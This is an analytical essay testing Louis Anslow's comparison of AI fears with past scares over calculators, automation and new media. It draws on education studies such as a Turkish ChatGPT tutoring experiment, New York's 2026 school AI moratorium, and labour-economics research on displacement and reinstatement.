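# Louis Anslow's comparisons of AI fears with past scares over calculators, automation and robots

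## Anslow, Pessimists Archive and the argument from past scares

Louis Anslow is a writer and technologist who curates Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter of old newspaper clippings. The clippings show people's fears about things that hardly anyone now minds, such as novels, bicycles, radio and the Walkman. According to Pessimists Archive, the project aims to educate people about technophobia and moral panics (widespread alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the evidence), and looking back at old fears is "the best antidote to fear of the new". The site also promotes technological progress, and displays the logos of organisations that support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow* page lists opinion columns he wrote between 2022 and 2024 on social media, deepfakes and the people he calls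 "AI doomers". Jason Feifer, not Anslow, hosts the Pessimists Archive podcast, and the views on it are not necessarily Anslow's.

Pessimists Archive reprints praise for its collection from well-known sceptics of AI alarm. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called it "invaluable" for putting present-day panics about technology in historical perspective. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wondered whether warnings of human extinction from AI would end up on the site once the alarm had died down. In his essay *AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the Archive's history "makes the pattern vividly clear", and that the present panic "is not even the first for AI". Andreessen goes beyond Pinker's point about perspective and uses the clippings to judge the present alarm, which requires a further argument.

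### The argument in steps

Written out, it goes like this:

1. Many technologies met with alarm when they were new.
2. The predicted harm did not occur, so the warnings were false alarms.
3. Today's alarm about AI resembles the alarm about those technologies.
4. Today's alarm about AI is therefore probably a false alarm too.

This is reasoning from a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely something is in a new case. Insurers do it every day, and there is nothing wrong with the form. But step 2 needs a fair count of past warnings, and step 3 has a gap. The clippings resemble today's alarm in their tone, their worry about the young and their talk of the end of work, but step 3 draws a conclusion about the technology itself.

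A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten came close to bridging that gap, with an example about young people. Suppose the old have always complained about the young, in the same words, whatever the young were actually like. Then the complaint carries no information about the young, and anyone who wants to know how they are doing must find a better measure. The same thought applied to technology can be put as Bayes' rule:

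odds of danger, given alarm = odds of danger beforehand × P(alarm if dangerous) ÷ P(alarm if harmless)

If people take fright at every new technology, alarm is equally probable whether the technology is dangerous or harmless, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. This favours Anslow, because it means alarm alone is no reason to fear AI, but it is no reason for reassurance either. For alarm to make AI look safer, dangerous technologies would have to attract less of it than harmless ones do. Another of the blog's readers took the logic that far, reasoning that big events usually come unpredicted, so a prediction of AI doom ought to make doom less likely. If alarm doesn't change the odds, the judgement still depends on the starting odds, which a collection of false alarms cannot supply.

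### What Anslow himself claims

In some places, Anslow uses the clippings to argue that old fears should make people check themselves for bias before they panic. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that the fears about AI are false.

In his newsletter, Pessimists Archive, Anslow mostly makes the weaker form of the argument. In March 2023 he published a decade-by-decade history of fears that machines would take all the jobs, and concluded only that the debate is about how fast technology will take jobs "and how many it will create". He added that a lost job is much easier to picture than a job nobody has invented yet. A reader can accept all of this and still worry. His 2026 posts rely more on suggestion. In June he compared Mythos, an AI model from the company Anthropic, with SATAN, a 1990s program for finding software vulnerabilities, which also caused a panic. In October he asked readers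 "Remind you of anything?" in a post about a 1976 computer proof that had mathematicians arguing over what a proof is.

Anslow makes stronger claims elsewhere. Big Think's *Louis Anslow* page summarises one of his articles as advice that Steven Spielberg and other artists shouldn't worry about losing their jobs, since AI helped to make *Jurassic Park*. His plainest statement came in November 2023, when he wrote in The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* that the risks of superintelligent AI are "purely theoretical and fictional" and amount to a popular science-fiction trope.

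In that column, Anslow wrote about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and did much to make AI risk a public topic. Bostrom had said on a podcast that fear of AI might swing "like a big wrecking ball" and end in an outright ban, which he would consider tragic. Anslow took this as a confession that the doomers had gone too far. But by Anslow's own account, Bostrom also said that concern about AI was still a little too low, and still rated hostile AI as likelier than a permanent ban. Anslow called that ranking "ignorant of history", but history doesn't quite support his criticism. The risks of a machine that nobody has built are bound to be theoretical, which doesn't make them fictional.

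I think the column's second argument, which does not depend on the fears being false, is the better of the two.

Anslow argues that false alarms do harm. He blames overstated fears of biotechnology for worsening malnutrition in poor countries, and half a century of opposition to nuclear power for keeping fossil-fuel plants running. Fears of extinction make this worse, because almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile to avoid it. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who suggested enforcing a treaty with air strikes on rogue data centres, and Bostrom's 2019 musings about a camera-covered necklace for mass surveillance.

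In a Guardian column about the television series *Black Mirror*, Anslow called this mistake the "Frankenstein fallacy", which he defined as running from "the speculative risks of the future" towards "the proven dangers of the past". Closing a nuclear plant and burning coal instead would be a clear example. He believes people of all parties are tempted to do this. In *Luddite Populism*, he and the writer Rob Tracinski also discussed how false nostalgia feeds hostility to technology on the left and the right.

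The fallacy came up again in 2026, when Stephen McBride, in *New Podcast*, introduced an interview with Anslow for the Rational Optimist Society, a group McBride co-founded. He opened by saying that panic over AI is nothing new, and cited the Walkman, coffee and chess as precedents. Yet he also promised listeners "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", which the announcement does not name, and a discussion of how to predict real technological risks more accurately. If that description of the interview is accurate, Anslow does not think every fear about AI is baseless. A second interview, on what McBride calls the "seven deadly cynics" who hold back new technology, included a discussion of why fear-mongers never face consequences for being wrong. That is a decent reason to archive their predictions, and an equally decent reason to archive reassurances that proved wrong.

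### Warnings that proved right

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized this style of argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He was responding to an online thread about old scares over coffee, and he called the reasoning the "coffeepocalypse" argument: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out fine, so AI will turn out fine too. He considered several charitable readings. If the example is meant to prove that experts can be wrong, it refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. If it is meant as a reminder that panics often come to nothing, others can point to dangers people worried about too little, such as tobacco, OxyContin and lead in petrol. To favour the first reminder over the second, someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks that nobody has done so and that perhaps nobody could.

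His last reading concerns how the example was found. A listener who hears that Russia has good tanks might think a Russian victory slightly more likely. But if the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the listener learns almost nothing, because Russia was sure to lead in at least one of a war's many aspects. Pessimists Archive goes looking for failed fears, so its examples don't show what share of all warnings failed. A thousand failed fears could come from 1,100 warnings or from 50,000.

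Leaded petrol is an awkward case for an archive of past scares, because the warnings were right, yet a newspaper clipping about them would look much like one about the dangers of bicycles. In 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of poisoning from the lead additive. The press wrote about "loony gas", and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of danger to the public at large. The industry kept selling leaded petrol, and the United States did not finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

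The best reply for Anslow is that the Archive corrects a lopsided memory. Once a technology becomes ordinary, people forget that anyone feared it; nostalgia "filters out pessimism", as he put it in a November 2026 post about the Walkman. That is fair, and it supports the weak claim. Alexander admits that his own side also uses single predictions picked because they failed. He had liked the AI researcher Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one.

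Alexander is also involved in the wider dispute. He co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. In autumn 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Pinker's essay discusses intelligence, consciousness and rationality, which are questions about what AI is like that clippings about past scares cannot settle.

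### Alarms that ended for other reasons

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten gave the examples of the ozone layer and the year-2000 bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. People who deny climate change like to cite both as false alarms by experts, although governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying ozone and firms spent heavily on repairing their software. One commenter had expected the year-2000 bug to cause serious damage because roughly half of small businesses did nothing about it, and was happy to be wrong. Another guessed that these businesses ran standard programs that the vendors had already fixed. The claim that people prevented a disaster therefore needs as much evidence as the claim that it was never going to happen. Acting on a warning can also do harm, as in Anslow's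 nuclear example.

Some alarms fade. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually over its effect on children. Politicians gain credit by sharing the concern and hand the problem to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Their results then come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and the cycle starts again. Orben's opening example is the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays.

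Pessimists Archive's *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021) is a cartoon based on Orben's article. It shows a row of imaginary research papers in which a meta-study clears novels of corrupting children, then films, then radio. This is more reassuring than Orben's account, in which most panics subside because a newer technology takes over the public's attention, and the evidence seldom settles anything. A fear can therefore drop out of the newspapers without anyone showing it was false, which weakens step 2 of the argument.

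Orben also doesn't think the past is a reliable guide. She writes that it is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and she expects a harmful one to arrive eventually. Waiting for proof is dangerous too, because by the time the damage is clear, a society may depend on the technology too heavily to change it easily. She prefers early decisions that people keep monitoring and can reverse to precautionary bans, which she considers extreme and likely to block useful inventions. Her work gives good support to step 1 of Anslow's argument but very little to step 4.

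### Which past cases count

Orben's examples are nearly all pastimes, such as novels, comics, radio, television and video games. AI seems tame compared with those but less so compared with tobacco and leaded petrol, and the clippings don't show which comparison is right. A reader replying to Anslow's history of job fears on Pessimists Archive wrote that the nearest precedent for automating human thought is the car's replacement of the horse, and added, "We're the horse now." On Alexander's blog, a reader granted that the argument works fairly well against fears about jobs or misinformation, where high-status people often panic about things they don't understand, but thought it fails against Russell and the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who know the technology from working on it. Their closest forerunners would be the Manhattan Project scientists who warned about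 nuclear war.

Anslow's answer to all such claims of novelty is that people always make them. He ended a June 2023 Pessimists Archive essay on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned about thinking machines in the middle of the last century, with the line "this time - like last time - it is different". The point is fair, because anyone who says that AI is unlike everything before it should explain the difference. But once someone has explained it, the failure of earlier explanations doesn't refute theirs. A reader replied under the essay that Wiener's generation was never close to building a machine with human-level intelligence, and that today's engineers are. The way to check that claim is to examine the machines.

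### Four questions for every case

Even the fear of coffee, the stock example of a silly scare, had some basis. In a footnote to his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that kings and queens feared people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and that organising there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. McBride, advertising Anslow's interview, credits coffee with helping to trigger the Enlightenment. The monarchs were right about what would happen, but later generations were glad that it did. Each of Anslow's comparisons therefore has to be checked against the same four questions, to avoid mistaking a correct prediction for a silly fear.

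1. What exactly did people fear, and who were they? A king's fear of sedition and a doctor's fear for the heart are separate predictions, even when both are about coffee.
2. Did it happen? Silence in later newspapers is weak evidence that it didn't, and a harm can arrive late, or fall on people whom no reporter asked.
3. What prevented or softened it? The prediction may have rested on a mistake, or people may have changed the technology, the law or their own habits in time.
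4. Does that cause also operate with AI? Governments could protect the ozone layer because they knew which chemicals to phase out and industry could make substitutes. An old false alarm is reassuring about AI only as far as whatever made it false is still at work.

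## Calculators in schools and ChatGPT

In January 2023, New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their computers, a few weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. In *Before the AI Panic*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter, Anslow wrote that the block brought to mind teachers' protests about computers, calculators, Wikipedia and Google. His main example was a 1984 newspaper article about the decline of the slide rule, which engineers used for multiplying and dividing before they had calculators. In the article, John Strack, a physics teacher, said that anybody can learn to punch numbers into a computer, but that a pupil who never learns the concepts won't be able to program one.

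Anslow put the two cases side by side, then moved on to music sampling and typewriters. He didn't claim that Strack was wrong, or that ChatGPT would do no harm in schools. He later told WIRED that schools are "quite impervious to change".

Pessimists Archive discusses the same article at greater length, and with more of an argument, in *When Educators Mourned the Slide Rule*. It grants that Strack's worry "may have been a valid concern in the past", but dismisses it today because people can easily find material for learning to program. Strack was worried about pupils skipping the concepts, whatever material they had. In a longer extract in Boing Boing's *Moral panic article from 1984 about the demise of slide rules* (2023), he calls the slide rule a good tool for teaching concepts but "not the only one". Boing Boing replied "Uh, replace the batteries?" to his question about what pupils would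 do when their batteries ran out.

The 1984 article has a better objection from the mathematician Bruce Campbell, who thought people who rely on a calculator can lose their sense of how big an answer should be. The Archive considers this outdated because calculators are much more advanced now. But a more advanced calculator doesn't help someone who types an extra zero and doesn't notice that the answer looks wrong.

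### What the protesters wanted

Pocket calculators quickly became cheap. In 1971 a model nicknamed the Bowmar Brain cost about $240, according to Computational Complexity's *The Calculator Transition* (2026). By 1976 the cheapest calculator cost $8, the historian Bronwen Everill writes in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025). *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) summarises a national assessment which found that 75 per cent of American nine-year-olds and 85 per cent of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one.

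Teachers had mixed feelings about calculators from the start. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974) reported how a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople responded to seven statements from the editors of a journal for mathematics teachers. Of the respondents, 72 per cent disagreed that every seventh grader (aged about 12) should get a calculator to use throughout secondary school. Some feared that pupils would come to depend on it or grow lazy, but others objected to the cost, or wanted to wait a year or two until pupils could calculate without it. However, 96 per cent agreed that calculators would let classes work on more realistic problems. People who quote only the 72 per cent figure make the respondents sound far more hostile to calculators than they were.

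The best-known protest took place in April 1986 at the annual meeting of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) in Washington. The NCTM adopted a policy there favouring calculators "at all levels" of school mathematics, with teachers to spend the time saved on understanding, reasoning and problem-solving. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, reported that a small group of teachers demonstrated outside the convention hotel with signs such as "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Their leader, John Saxon, was a retired Air Force officer who published back-to-basics mathematics textbooks in Oklahoma, so he had a commercial interest in drill. According to a profile in Education Week (1993), most state textbook committees had rejected his books because they didn't follow the NCTM's guidelines.

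Saxon objected to calculators only for younger children. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that they had their place in high school, and maybe in junior high. He thought younger children would treat the calculator as "a magic box" and refuse the dull work that builds a sense of number. An unsigned online retelling of the picket, *Math Teachers Stage a Calculated Protest Over Calculator Use in Elementary Classrooms*, says about 20 people protested. It also quotes John Dossey, the NCTM's president-elect, as saying the council meant children to use calculators "after the child knows math facts". If that quotation is accurate, both sides wanted children to learn arithmetic first and disagreed mainly about how long to wait before introducing calculators.

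A photograph of teachers picketing against calculators now circulates online, often with the wrong date. In April 2025 the education newsletter OpenEd dated it to 1969, a year before pocket calculators went on sale anywhere. The National (2026) describes a 1986 Associated Press article with a photograph of teachers whose signs read "Hands off calculators until upper grades", which fits Saxon's picket. The text of Anslow's newsletter mentions protests about calculators but neither this picket nor the 1969 date, so there is no good reason to blame him for the error. The wrong date makes the teachers look frightened of a machine they had barely seen, when they had known it for over a decade.

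The words "until upper grades" matter even more, because the protesters predicted that calculators would weaken children's arithmetic if introduced before the basics. A teenager who happily uses a calculator today after years of arithmetic without one is not evidence against that prediction.

### How schools adapted

The record on calculators supports Anslow's remark to WIRED. More than ten years after prices collapsed, Marilyn Suydam, an education professor who had studied the subject extensively, told the Los Angeles Times that between 20 and 50 per cent of elementary classes used calculators to some extent. She blamed the low number on resistance from parents and teachers. Even in 1990, 47 per cent of fourth graders never used a calculator in mathematics lessons, according to a federal survey cited in *Is AI the new calculator controversy*, an article in the student newspaper Lane Tech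 Champion.

Exams were part of the reason. F. Joe Crosswhite, then president of the NCTM, complained in Education Week (1985) that teachers taught to standardized tests full of basic problems, and that obsolete material would stay in the curriculum until it left the tests. Chicago's schools found a sensible way around this in 1987, when they began giving calculators to all 200,000 pupils in grades 4 to 8. *In 'Bold Stroke,' Chicago To Issue Calculators to All 4th-8th Graders* (Rothman, 1987) describes a plan to test the pupils every quarter, without calculators to check computation and with them to assess harder skills. Saxon said the officials "ought to be thrown in jail", and noted that Japanese pupils, who did not use calculators in class, far outperformed Americans. But calculators were still scarce in American classrooms, so they can hardly have caused much of that gap.

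The argument over calculators went on for years. In 1988 the NCTM asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse its policy, and Mathis (1988) reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn’t Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that the request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting. Calculators spread after the NCTM published new standards in 1989, and the SAT, the main college entrance exam, first allowed them in 1994. Yet in 1997 the education secretary, Richard Riley, still wanted only limited use of them on proposed national tests, the Associated Press reporter Greene wrote in *No Calculators For Proposed Tests On Math, Says Riley*.

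Teachers also acted on Campbell's worry. At an elementary school in Santa Ana, California, a fourth-grade class used calculators and restaurant menus to plan a meal for $25, including tax and tip. When one group had spent $24.78, the visiting teacher made the class estimate the change before working it out. The school also kept a weekly speed test in basic arithmetic, with prizes. Some educators credited the calculator with reviving estimation, which schools had long neglected. One of the fears in Anslow's clipping therefore concerned a real weakness, which teachers addressed by changing what they taught.

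### What the calculator studies found

In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 79 studies to test whether calculators weakened pupils' maths skills. Pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved them. The exception was grade 4, where sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

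Fourth graders are nine or ten and still learning long multiplication and division, so this exception looks rather like what Saxon predicted. But it is only one grade, and Saxon would have expected even more harm among younger children, which Hembree and Dessart did not find.

In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found that pupils' operational and problem-solving skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators the results were mixed, but she found no case in which calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills. Her work grew out of her 2000 dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, which Dessart supervised and which followed Hembree's methods, so it is a useful update but not an entirely independent check.

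The philosopher Cristina Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reviewed this research in *The calculator analogy* to compare it with the evidence on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They report that the biggest gains came from courses that teachers had designed around the calculator, and that good teaching mattered more than owning the device. The fear of a general loss of skill was therefore a false alarm mostly in schools that kept teaching arithmetic. The comparison is reassuring about ChatGPT only if pupils who use it keep learning to write and reason.

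### The Turkish experiment

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, and published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems on it, and then they sat an exam on the same material without any help.

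The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only in what they could use during the practice period. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but with instructions to give hints but not the answer. The researchers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

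During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books and notes, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without a chatbot, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as them. The GPT Base group also didn't realise that they had learned less, which is worrying because students who don't notice the problem have little reason to study differently.

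Many students had asked GPT Base for the answer, so the natural explanation for the harm is that they skipped the work that practice is for. But GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both held back answers and had the right solutions to work from. Without them, GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from bad explanations. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should reduce the harm from bad explanations but also makes copying more rewarding.

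The result weakens the strong form of the calculator comparison. Voinea and colleagues note that pupils who practised with calculators and then sat exams without them gained little but lost nothing. Students who did the same with GPT Base were worse off. The comparison keeps some force, because a fairly modest redesign removed most of the damage. Even so, GPT Tutor's very large advantage in practice brought no clear gain in the exam, and four sessions are too few to show what happens over years of schooling.

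Other research looks more favourable. In a review that appeared in print in 2026, Voinea and colleagues report that four large meta-analyses from 2025 linked LLM use to moderate or large gains in achievement. They also cite an experiment in which students who revised AI-written drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote their papers alone. But most of the studies in the meta-analyses were short, often lasting only weeks, and had no follow-up tests. The studies also measured achievement in many different ways, which matters because the practice scores alone would have made GPT Base look like a great success in the Turkish experiment.

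Teachers' impressions are gloomier. *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (Axios, 2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55 per cent of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57 per cent said AI makes it harder to gauge what students know. The poll recorded teachers' opinions and did not measure cheating. The second figure is still serious, because teachers can't help students with difficulties they can't see.

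### How good is the comparison?

With both calculators and ChatGPT, it matters whether students learn the skill before they use the tool. In 1975 Frank Hawthorne of the New York State Education Department told the journalist Deedee Pendleton that a calculator was valuable only to someone who understood the ideas behind its answers. Likewise, a student who can't yet write an essay may not see what is wrong with a chatbot's draft.

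The comparison also depends on schools changing their tests and assignments. In Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, a group of academics argue that calculators broadened mathematics teaching and that AI could do the same for the humanities. They want teachers to assume that students will use AI when designing assignments, and to rely less on the college essay. This plan is reasonable and resembles what Chicago did in 1987. But as evidence of resistance, the academics cite only the 72 per cent figure from the 1974 survey. They also say little about how students will learn to write if they do less writing.

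That is harder to solve for writing than it was for arithmetic, because a calculator does much less of a task than an LLM can. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into input, transformation and output. Someone splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator must still choose the numbers, decide to divide, and make sense of the result, so the calculator takes over only the transformation. An LLM can also suggest the question, plan the argument, write the essay and revise it. A teacher can find out whether a pupil can divide by giving a test without calculators, but an essay written at home doesn't show which parts of the thinking the student did.

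Calculators are also more reliable than LLMs. A calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time, and a pupil can check it by hand. An LLM's answers vary, and a wrong one may be just as fluent as a right one. AI also arrived faster. Schools had roughly 20 years between the first cheap calculators and the SAT's acceptance of them, while New York's schools were blocking ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

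Everill doubts that the history supports the comparison. She thinks advocates of AI in schools suffer from survivorship bias. Because calculators caught on, their success looks inevitable and the people who objected look silly. In her account, their success depended on a lot of work and luck. Teachers spent years asking for training in when to use calculators. Texas Instruments, which wasn't the first company to make a graphing calculator, got ahead by helping teachers and textbook publishers with lessons. Its TI-84 Plus has barely changed since 2004, which suits teachers because its functions are limited and it doesn't give students access to the internet or AI during an exam.

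This is the most useful part of her criticism. Schools accepted calculators knowing their limits, but AI keeps changing and, as Everill complains, companies are pushing homework tools meant to shortcut learning. GPT Tutor suggests that a limited chatbot is possible, but a student who uses it at school may have an ordinary chatbot at home.

### New York changes its mind again

New York City lifted its block on ChatGPT within months, and for a while this looked like an ideal example for the Archive. In March 2026 the city's education department published preliminary guidelines for using AI in schools. Parents, teachers and elected officials then rallied for a two-year moratorium and delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures, according to WNYC's *AI Creeps Into the Classroom*. Noel Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents' organising with forcing the city to act.

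On 2 September 2026, New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI up to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported that pupils with disabilities and those learning English may keep their assistive technology. The city will also allow five pilot programmes for at most 50,000 high school students and give all high school students lessons twice a year in thinking critically about AI, according to its announcement, reproduced in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Los Angeles went further the same week and suspended AI on school devices in every grade for the school year.

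Critics promptly compared Mamdani's decision to the calculator panic. The National also quoted Scott Kupor, a federal official, who warned that it would mainly hurt pupils who can't afford access outside school. Chicago's head of mathematics made the same argument for free calculators in 1987. The objection is strong if AI helps children learn, but if they mostly use it as the Turkish students used GPT Base, the children without it may be better off.

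Mamdani's own reason was that children should learn from teachers first and "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Saxon's picketers wanted something similar, and New York, like them, is stricter with younger children. Enforcement will be difficult because AI is already built into much classroom software and children have phones. A school administrator in Princeton saw the same problem with calculators in 1976, and thought the real danger was that schools would ignore the question "because the kid has them anyway". New York has appointed a coalition of students, parents, educators and experts to assess the moratorium and the pilots and recommend what the city should do in later years.

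## Automation scares and AI unemployment

Anslow made his case about jobs in a 2016 article for the online history magazine Timeline, *Robots have been about to take all the jobs for more than 200 years*. He answered its subtitle, "Is it really different this time?", with old headlines. He returned to the subject in his March 2023 newsletter for Pessimists Archive, *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*.

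The newsletter starts in the 1920s, when the New York Times reviewed a book under the headline "Will Machines Devour Man?". In 1931 Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the Great Depression. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* predicted a world without work, yet when Anslow wrote in 2023 the United States had just recorded its best employment figures since the 1960s. A much earlier example appears in the World Economic Forum's *Automation anxiety dates back to the late 16th century* (2020), which repeats the story that Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because it would take young women's work.

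Anslow concedes that the real question is how fast technology takes jobs "and how many it will create". Headlines show what people expected, not how many jobs were lost or created, so they can't be used to answer that question.

Some of the people in the newsletter weren't predicting permanent joblessness. It quotes John Maynard Keynes on the "new disease" of technological unemployment, meaning job loss caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears. In the 1930 essay that made the phrase famous, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes called it a temporary phase. He also looked forward to a 15-hour working week, but he was wrong about that.

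The dates in the newsletter are more useful than the quotations because they show that alarm rose after the slump of 1920–21, in the Great Depression, and around the recessions of 1958 and 1961. Machines spread in good years too, but people mostly blamed them when unemployment was already high. If that is why the old alarms were false, the next question is whether people are making the same mistake about AI.

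### The scare of 1955 to 1966

By the mid-1950s Ford was replacing assembly-line workers with machines, automatic lifts were putting operators out of work, and Norbert Wiener had for years been predicting factories without employees. Some Americans wanted Congress to investigate. President Eisenhower dismissed the alarm in 1955 with the same argument Anslow now makes about AI, saying that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless".

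Recessions that began in 1957 and 1960 made Eisenhower look wrong for a while. In February 1961, Time magazine published "The Automation Jobless". The article acknowledged that service and office work had made up for many of the lost factory jobs, but warned that automation was now reaching offices and that the new industries had few jobs for unskilled people. In 1962, President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers.

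Economists disagreed about the cause of the unemployment. Some thought the unemployed lacked the skills needed to work with the new machines, so more spending in the economy wouldn't get them hired. Kennedy's economic advisers thought that spending was too low, and that employers would hire the same people once spending rose. The two theories therefore predicted different results from a tax cut.

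In March 1964, a month after signing a large tax cut, President Johnson received *The Triple Revolution*, an open memorandum from a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Its three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the group's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The group argued that cybernation would give the country almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. Because most people got their income from a job, the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

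The official unemployment rate fell from an average of 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 5.2 per cent in 1964 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. Computers kept spreading throughout those years, and employers hired many of the people the pessimists had considered unemployable.

The tax cut was not the only reason unemployment fell. Johnson also spent heavily on the Vietnam War and on social programmes, and the armed forces grew by about a million between 1961 and 1969. Most of the recruits were young men who might otherwise have been looking for work, and the official rate covers only civilians. By 1969 inflation was above 5 per cent, a sign that spending had outrun what the economy could produce. The low rate of 1969 shows that the unemployment of 1961 came mainly from weak spending, since stronger spending removed it, but it doesn't show that automation creates full employment by itself.

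A national commission on technology, automation and economic progress, which Congress set up in 1964, reached much the same view in its 1966 report. It found that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but not faster than demand, and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", which fits Anslow's argument. But the commission considered the alarm false only for the country as a whole, and justified for some people. It proposed a minimum income for families and wanted the government to employ people who still couldn't find work.

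### What the average hides

The 1969 unemployment rate of 3.5 per cent averaged 3.1 per cent for white workers and 6.4 per cent for everyone else. The gap between people whose jobs had disappeared and people who had not yet started work is harder to find in official statistics, because measuring it requires following individuals for years.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines the automation of telephone operators' work. Early in the 20th century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, in over half of the national network. Cities changed over in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just lost their operators with similar cities that still had them.

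Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them, because growth in secretarial, restaurant and other work made up for the lost switchboard jobs. But ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the change were more likely to have stopped working than operators in cities that had not changed over, and those who still worked were more often in lower-paid occupations.

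The fear of dial telephones looks like a false alarm if judged only by young women's employment, but not if judged by what happened to the operators who were dismissed. Losses can also last much longer than ten years. Axios' *The future began four decades ago* (2019) reports the economic historian Carl Frey's view that history gives the pessimists a strong case. His main example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, when ordinary workers' wages stagnated for decades while output grew. Living standards eventually rose enormously, but many of the workers who had lost their trades died before then.

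### Displacement and reinstatement

Economists call it displacement when machines take over tasks from workers, and reinstatement when new tasks bring workers back. A hypothetical insurance company shows how the two are related.

The company employs 100 clerks to process claims. It buys software that does the work of 30 of them, which leaves 70. The software also makes insurance cheaper, so the company sells 10 per cent more of it and needs 77 clerks. Finally, it opens a department to investigate frauds that nobody had time to look into before, and hires 23 people for it:

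100 − 30 + 7 + 23 = 100

The company again employs 100 people, although the 23 investigators may not be the clerks who left. If the new department needs only ten people, the company ends up with 87 workers. With the same software, total employment depends on how much new work appears.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States from changes in workers' share of each industry's income. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year, while reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent. Over 30 years, a shortfall of 0.35 per cent a year reduces the demand for labour by about a tenth, unless economic growth makes up for it.

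The automation scare of 1955 to 1966 falls entirely within the period when new tasks kept pace with lost ones, so Eisenhower was right about his own time. New tasks had stopped keeping pace decades before ChatGPT. There was still no mass unemployment in 2017, because weak demand for labour can hold down wages instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the new tasks from income shares rather than observing them directly, but the estimated change between the periods is large.

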